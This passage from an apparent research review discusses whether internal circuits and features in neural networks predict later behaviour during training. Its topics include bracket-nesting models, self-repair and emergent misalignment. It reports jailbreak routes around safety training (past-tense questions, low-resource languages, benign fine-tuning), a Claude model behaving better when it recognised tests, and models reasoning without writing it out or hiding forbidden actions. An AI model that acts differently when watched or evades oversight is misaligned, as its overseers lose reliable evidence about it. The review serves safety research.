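When other models with the same depth and weight decay were available, those settings alone gave the best prediction. Internal measurements became useful when the settings were new, as they usually are for a developer training a new model. But the general statistics, such as the share of attention on the last tenth of the string, predicted slightly better than the hierarchical head. They can be measured without the concept of nesting, so a successful prediction doesn't show that the researchers' interpretation of the head was needed.

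### Whether causal circuits predict better

Li and colleagues tested the common assumption among researchers that the circuit causing a behaviour is its best predictor. They forced every head in the bracket models to attend equally to all earlier tokens.

The hierarchical heads were mainly of two types. Violation-detecting heads attend to the points where closing brackets outnumber opening ones. Sign-matching heads attend to those points only if closing brackets also outnumber opening ones at the end of the string, and otherwise attend to the other points. The presence of either type predicted about equally well that a model would follow the nesting rule. As expected, the ablation made models with violation-detecting heads follow the rule less often. But it made models with sign-matching heads follow the rule more often, so those heads had been suppressing the behaviour that their presence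 predicted.

Li and colleagues got this result only when they sorted heads by their attention on the new strings. When they sorted them by their attention on familiar strings, which is all a forecaster would have, ablation tended to reduce nesting for both types. A quarter of the heads that were sign-matching on familiar strings switched to attending to violations on the new ones, which may partly explain the difference. In the question task, heads that attended to the main auxiliary were a sign of the structural rule, but ablating them changed the results by less than one percentage point on average.

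A circuit can therefore help predict a behaviour without causing it. Li and colleagues suggest that the sign-matching heads could be by-products of learning to nest. The working definition of a weak but growing circuit would exclude such a head, because it requires that ablation reduce performance. A developer who only wants a warning of the behaviour could still track the head, but removing it to prevent the behaviour would make the behaviour stronger.

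The argument for using causal circuits is that a correlation may fail when conditions change. The hierarchical head's score fell from 0.85 to 0.73 on unfamiliar training settings, and estimating the correlation required many trained models. Li and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Huang and colleagues, which found that causal features predicted a language model's errors on unfamiliar inputs better than non-causal features did. A causal account can also help researchers choose which inputs to test. Li and colleagues mention a 2026 study by Gurnee and others, who used their account of how a model performs a counting task to construct text that would mislead it. Similarly, Gao and colleagues used a weight-sparse circuit to predict that the model would make mistakes on long lists.

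These results are compatible because "causal" covers several kinds of evidence. Li and colleagues show that one ablation can be a poor guide to how well a pattern predicts what the model does. Huang and colleagues show that causal features can be the better predictors when researchers have identified them well. Both studies made their predictions from trained models, so neither result concerns a circuit that is still weak.

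Researchers can test a structure's role in later behaviour more directly by changing when it forms. Biderman and colleagues describe an experiment on language models that suddenly develop an internal representation of syntax. The experimenters changed when this representation formed and confirmed that its formation led to a later improvement in grammar. Such an experiment requires repeated training runs and a structure that researchers already know how to promote or delay.

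### An internal signal without the behaviour

Part or all of a circuit can be present without visible behaviour, as two earlier cases show. Memorisation hid the modular-addition circuit, and previous-token heads formed in models that never developed induction. Lam-Muir (2026), in *Behaviour Is an Incomplete Measure of Reasoning Development*, looked for fainter signs in a 30-million-parameter network that applies the same four layers repeatedly. The network answers questions by following a chain of relations through an artificial world, like working out who someone's teacher's brother is. There are 40 possible answers, so guessing gives an accuracy of 0.025.

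At one point in training, a measure of the network's internal response to a question's content reached 93.25, above the threshold of 89.5 that Lam-Muir had set in advance. A control for how the network parsed the question scored 88.5. Accuracy on new two-step questions was still 0.025, no better than guessing. The network was therefore processing something about the content before it could answer these questions, although the margin over the threshold was modest.

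Lam-Muir also trained probes to read the correct answer from the network's state on questions the network had not yet answered correctly. With questions written as English-like sentences, the probes were right 5.6 per cent of the time. This is more than double the rate for guessing, but a baseline that used the frequency of each answer scored 4.8 per cent. When Lam-Muir shuffled the answers 1,000 times, the probes did at least as well on 12 of the shuffled sets. The evidence was clearer in a separate network trained on questions written in symbols, where the probes were right 10.2 per cent of the time, compared with 4.6 per cent in an untrained network. None of the 1,000 shuffles reached 10.2 per cent.

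Even the clearer result shows only that the information was available. A probe can combine pieces of information that the network never combines, and Lam-Muir did not ablate or patch anything to see whether the network used the information. It is also unclear how such signals relate to later learning. After mastering two-step questions, the network trained on English-like sentences took 13,055 epochs to master three-step questions, then only 8 more to master four-step ones. During those 13,055 epochs, it never answered more than 3 of 40 new four-step questions correctly, and by the end it answered none correctly. The ability to handle longer chains may have been developing without showing in the network's answers, or the network may have learned it quickly once it had mastered three-step questions.

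Lam-Muir found that tracking the probes through training would not give a valid growth curve, because they used only questions that the network still got wrong. Questions left the sample as soon as the network learned them. Suppose half the questions are easy, with a probe accuracy of 10 per cent, and half are hard, with an accuracy of 4 per cent. Once the network answers all the easy questions correctly, the average falls from 7 to 4 per cent, even if the signal for every remaining question is unchanged. Lam-Muir looked for a fixed set of questions that the network kept failing, with at least two for each answer, but no such set existed even across two successive checkpoints. Anyone studying a weak circuit on failed examples could have the same problem.

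### Abilities that fine-tuning hides

Fine-tuning can stop a model from showing an ability while leaving the underlying circuit working. In *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks* (2023), Jain, Kirk and colleagues trained small transformers on artificial tasks, then fine-tuned them until an ability seemed to disappear. In many cases, fine-tuning had made only small changes, which they call a wrapper, on top of the original computation. A little further training on a related task then brought the ability back.

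Safety training of language models can be similarly shallow. Biderman and colleagues cite studies in which researchers undid it by fine-tuning on harmless data, or got around it by asking questions in the past tense or in a language with little training data. A circuit for a hazardous ability would therefore be good evidence of what someone could get the model to do, even if the model refuses in ordinary tests, but weaker evidence of how often the model will do it in normal use.

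Something similar happened without fine-tuning in the bracket models of Li and colleagues. Of the 30 one-layer models trained without weight decay, 18 classified the new strings by the first bracket alone. This rule would have misclassified half of the invalid training strings, yet these models classified familiar strings almost perfectly. Some other computation must have overridden the rule on familiar strings but not on the new ones.

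Li and colleagues suspect that some models retain a circuit from earlier in training. Many one-layer models seemed to pass through a stage of using the first-bracket rule, and none of those trained with weight decay still used it at the end. They inferred this from the models' answers and did not isolate the circuit. If they are right, a circuit can weaken until it has no detectable effect on a model's answers to familiar inputs, yet still determine its answers to unfamiliar ones.

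### The behaviour without the expected circuit

A model can have a behaviour even if the expected circuit is absent or ablating it does little. Nearly a third of the bracket models that mostly followed the nesting rule had no hierarchical head. Li and colleagues note that a transformer can judge nesting with almost uniform attention, so these models may have used a different method.

Components can also take over from one another. In the study that first described GPT-2 small's circuit for indirect object identification, ablating all the name-mover heads lowered the logit difference by only about 5 per cent. Other heads, which had contributed little before, began to copy the right name. Researchers call this self-repair, and call the replacements backup heads.

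In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024), Rushing and Nanda found that part of self-repair comes from the model's final rescaling step, which divides the residual stream by its overall size. If removing a head makes the stream smaller, the model divides by a smaller number, and every remaining contribution counts for slightly more. They also found that self-repair is usually incomplete and varies from prompt to prompt, so researchers can't correct for it by multiplying every result by a fixed number.

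Backup components make growth particularly hard to measure. Suppose a head adds 2 to the right answer's logit, but a backup replaces 1.5 of that when a researcher ablates the head, so the measured effect is 0.5. If the backup later weakens and replaces only 0.5, the measured effect rises to 1.5, although the head has not changed. Ablating the backup together with the head would prevent this error, but the researcher first has to find the backup.

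Backup circuits may also be less reliable on unfamiliar inputs. When Li and colleagues ablated attention in the bracket models, accuracy on familiar strings fell by only 0.6 per cent on average, but accuracy on new strings often changed substantially. The correlation between the two effects was 0.24. They suggest that backup circuits made up for the ablation on familiar strings but failed to do so on new ones. A small effect on familiar data is therefore weak evidence that a component is unimportant.

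Interpretable components can also be unnecessary for the finished model. Some neurons in image classifiers respond mainly to one class of image, and researchers once hoped to use them to explain the networks. According to Biderman and colleagues, later work found that these selective neurons damaged performance, and a 2023 study explained them as remnants of early training. Monitoring selectivity would have tracked a real change in the network, but not the source of its final accuracy.

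### Signs of unwanted traits

Early detection would be most valuable for traits developers don't want, such as dishonesty. The best-studied example is emergent misalignment, the broad misbehaviour that can follow narrow fine-tuning. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on incorrect answers in narrow subjects, such as health advice. They used a sparse autoencoder to find features that had become more active, then added each feature to the activations or subtracted it to test its effect.

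The feature with the strongest effect was the "toxic persona" feature, which in ordinary text activates on material such as quotations from morally dubious characters. Adding it to the original model produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from a misaligned model reduced them. These results are causal evidence that the feature contributes to the behaviour, although they don't show how the model computes the feature.

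The researchers also varied the proportion of incorrect examples in the fine-tuning data. The proportion needed to produce misaligned answers ranged from 25 to 75 per cent, depending on the subject. In some cases the toxic-persona feature was already more active at 5 per cent, when the model still scored zero on the tests for misalignment.

The feature therefore rose at a lower share of incorrect data than misaligned answers did, but each share was tested on a separately fine-tuned model, so this doesn't show that the feature gives advance warning within one training run. A model fine-tuned on 5 per cent incorrect data is not an early checkpoint of one fine-tuned on 75 per cent, and it may never become misaligned. If it doesn't, an alarm based on the feature would be a false alarm by the standard used for forecasts. Nghiem and colleagues' monitor did follow individual runs, and its median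 lead time was zero. Measuring the toxic-persona feature every few steps, in runs that become misaligned and in runs that don't, would show whether it gives earlier warning than that monitor.

A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) reports that the rate of misaligned behaviour fell to zero when Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5. This happened because the model had become much better at recognising tests and chose the most ethical action in them. When Anthropic researchers subtracted a direction in the activations associated with this recognition, the rate rose to about 8 per cent.

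That figure shows that a clean behavioural result at a checkpoint can depend on whether the model detects the test. This is a bigger problem when comparing checkpoints, because a fall in misbehaviour during training could mean either that the trait is weakening or that the model is getting better at detecting tests. The figure is not an estimate of how often the model would misbehave in deployment. The intervention could also have changed other things, and Google DeepMind describes ruling out such side effects as a central difficulty of this work.

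### When nobody knows which circuit to look for

The OpenAI researchers found the toxic-persona feature by comparing a normal model with one that was already misaligned. A developer watching for a new trait has no misaligned model to compare against, so they don't know which features to rank or which prompts would reveal them. Li and colleagues had a similar advantage in the bracket task, because they knew both candidate rules and had strings that distinguished them.

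Without this knowledge, a search can find plausible structures that explain little. Lee and colleagues list three common failings of features that researchers identify by intervention: the features affect several behaviours, they have inconsistent effects on similar inputs, and several different features seem to control the same behaviour. The first is the lack of specificity already seen in circuits of heads and MLP blocks. A feature can also depend on the text used to find it. In one study they cite, a feature for refusing requests, found in chat-formatted text, did not carry over to ordinary web text.

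A search that finds nothing is even harder to interpret. Henry (2026), in *Whatever the Odds*, quotes Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who led the modular-addition study, as optimistic that interpretability can "*demonstrate* misalignment, but failure to do so tells us little." To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that 5 per cent of training runs develop a hidden trait, and that a search finds the trait in half of those runs but also raises a false alarm in 5 per cent of the others. A positive result would raise the probability of the trait from 5 to about 34 per cent, enough to justify a closer look, but a negative result would lower it only to 2.7 per cent.

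In practice the developer wouldn't know these rates, because nobody can count how often a search misses unidentified traits. The developer could estimate them by planting traits. Google DeepMind describes an exercise in which researchers gave a model a hidden goal through fine-tuning and asked others to discover it. To adapt this for weak circuits, researchers could give investigators only the early checkpoints of several runs and ask which runs would develop an unwanted trait. Some runs would need to have no planted trait, so that the exercise could also measure false alarms.

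Planted traits may be easier to find than natural ones. Google DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that responds only when a model explicitly admits that it should lie. Such a detector could score perfectly on a test full of these admissions and still miss strategic deception. If planted traits are easier to find, a method's success on them would overestimate how well it finds natural ones.

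### Hopes for early detection and the move to nearer-term work

Supporters of early detection argue that it could prevent harm that later fixes only cover up. Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* describes a future in which researchers find problems as they arise, trace their causes and make precise repairs. Lee and colleagues hope researchers will eventually use a model's internals to predict which inputs will cause trouble before anyone sees a failure, though they think current methods fall short. Biderman and colleagues want developers to recognise an undesirable change during training and adjust the data before it becomes established. They cite evidence that a model's intermediate checkpoints are better predictors of what it will memorise than smaller, fully trained models are. This is encouraging for monitoring, although the checkpoint method wasn't accurate enough to predict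 which specific passages a large model would memorise.

Two leading interpretability teams have moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. Google DeepMind says that its own and others' progress towards this goal has been disappointing. Most existing techniques work poorly on large models that reason at length and act through many steps. Google DeepMind also cites self-repair as an obstacle, because it prevents researchers from getting clean information from causal interventions.

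The team had expected classifiers built on sparse autoencoder features to generalise better to unfamiliar data than ordinary ones, because they were easier to interpret. They mostly did not, and this was one of the results that changed the team's mind. The team now chooses concrete tasks, such as stopping emergent misalignment without changing the training data, and tries the simplest method first. The direction used on Sonnet 4.5 came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did not beat it.

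A year later, Anthropic's team announced a similar change. It now favours research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). One reason is that models' written reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide to what they are doing. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Another reason is the growing need to investigate real incidents, including cyberattacks on real systems and attempts to hide forbidden actions.

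Both teams still want to use internals to detect problems. Lindsey wants to catch misaligned behaviour as it happens in training and to anticipate how training will affect a model's alignment. But the teams no longer believe that researchers should first work out the network's mechanisms in full. A partial sign that predicts behaviour, like the heads in the bracket models, fits the new priorities well.

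Some researchers think the change gives up too much. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argued that the most important scientific advances often come from open-ended curiosity, and that nobody could have justified them in advance by their practical uses. Another replied that most progress is incremental, and that modest methods can reduce risk substantially. For weak circuits, the disagreement is about whether to look for reliable signs of known problems now or to study how circuits form in the hope of recognising unknown problems later. The first approach gives quicker feedback, because researchers can compare each sign with an easy-to-run behavioural test at the same checkpoint, but it offers little protection against a trait that nobody has thought to test for.
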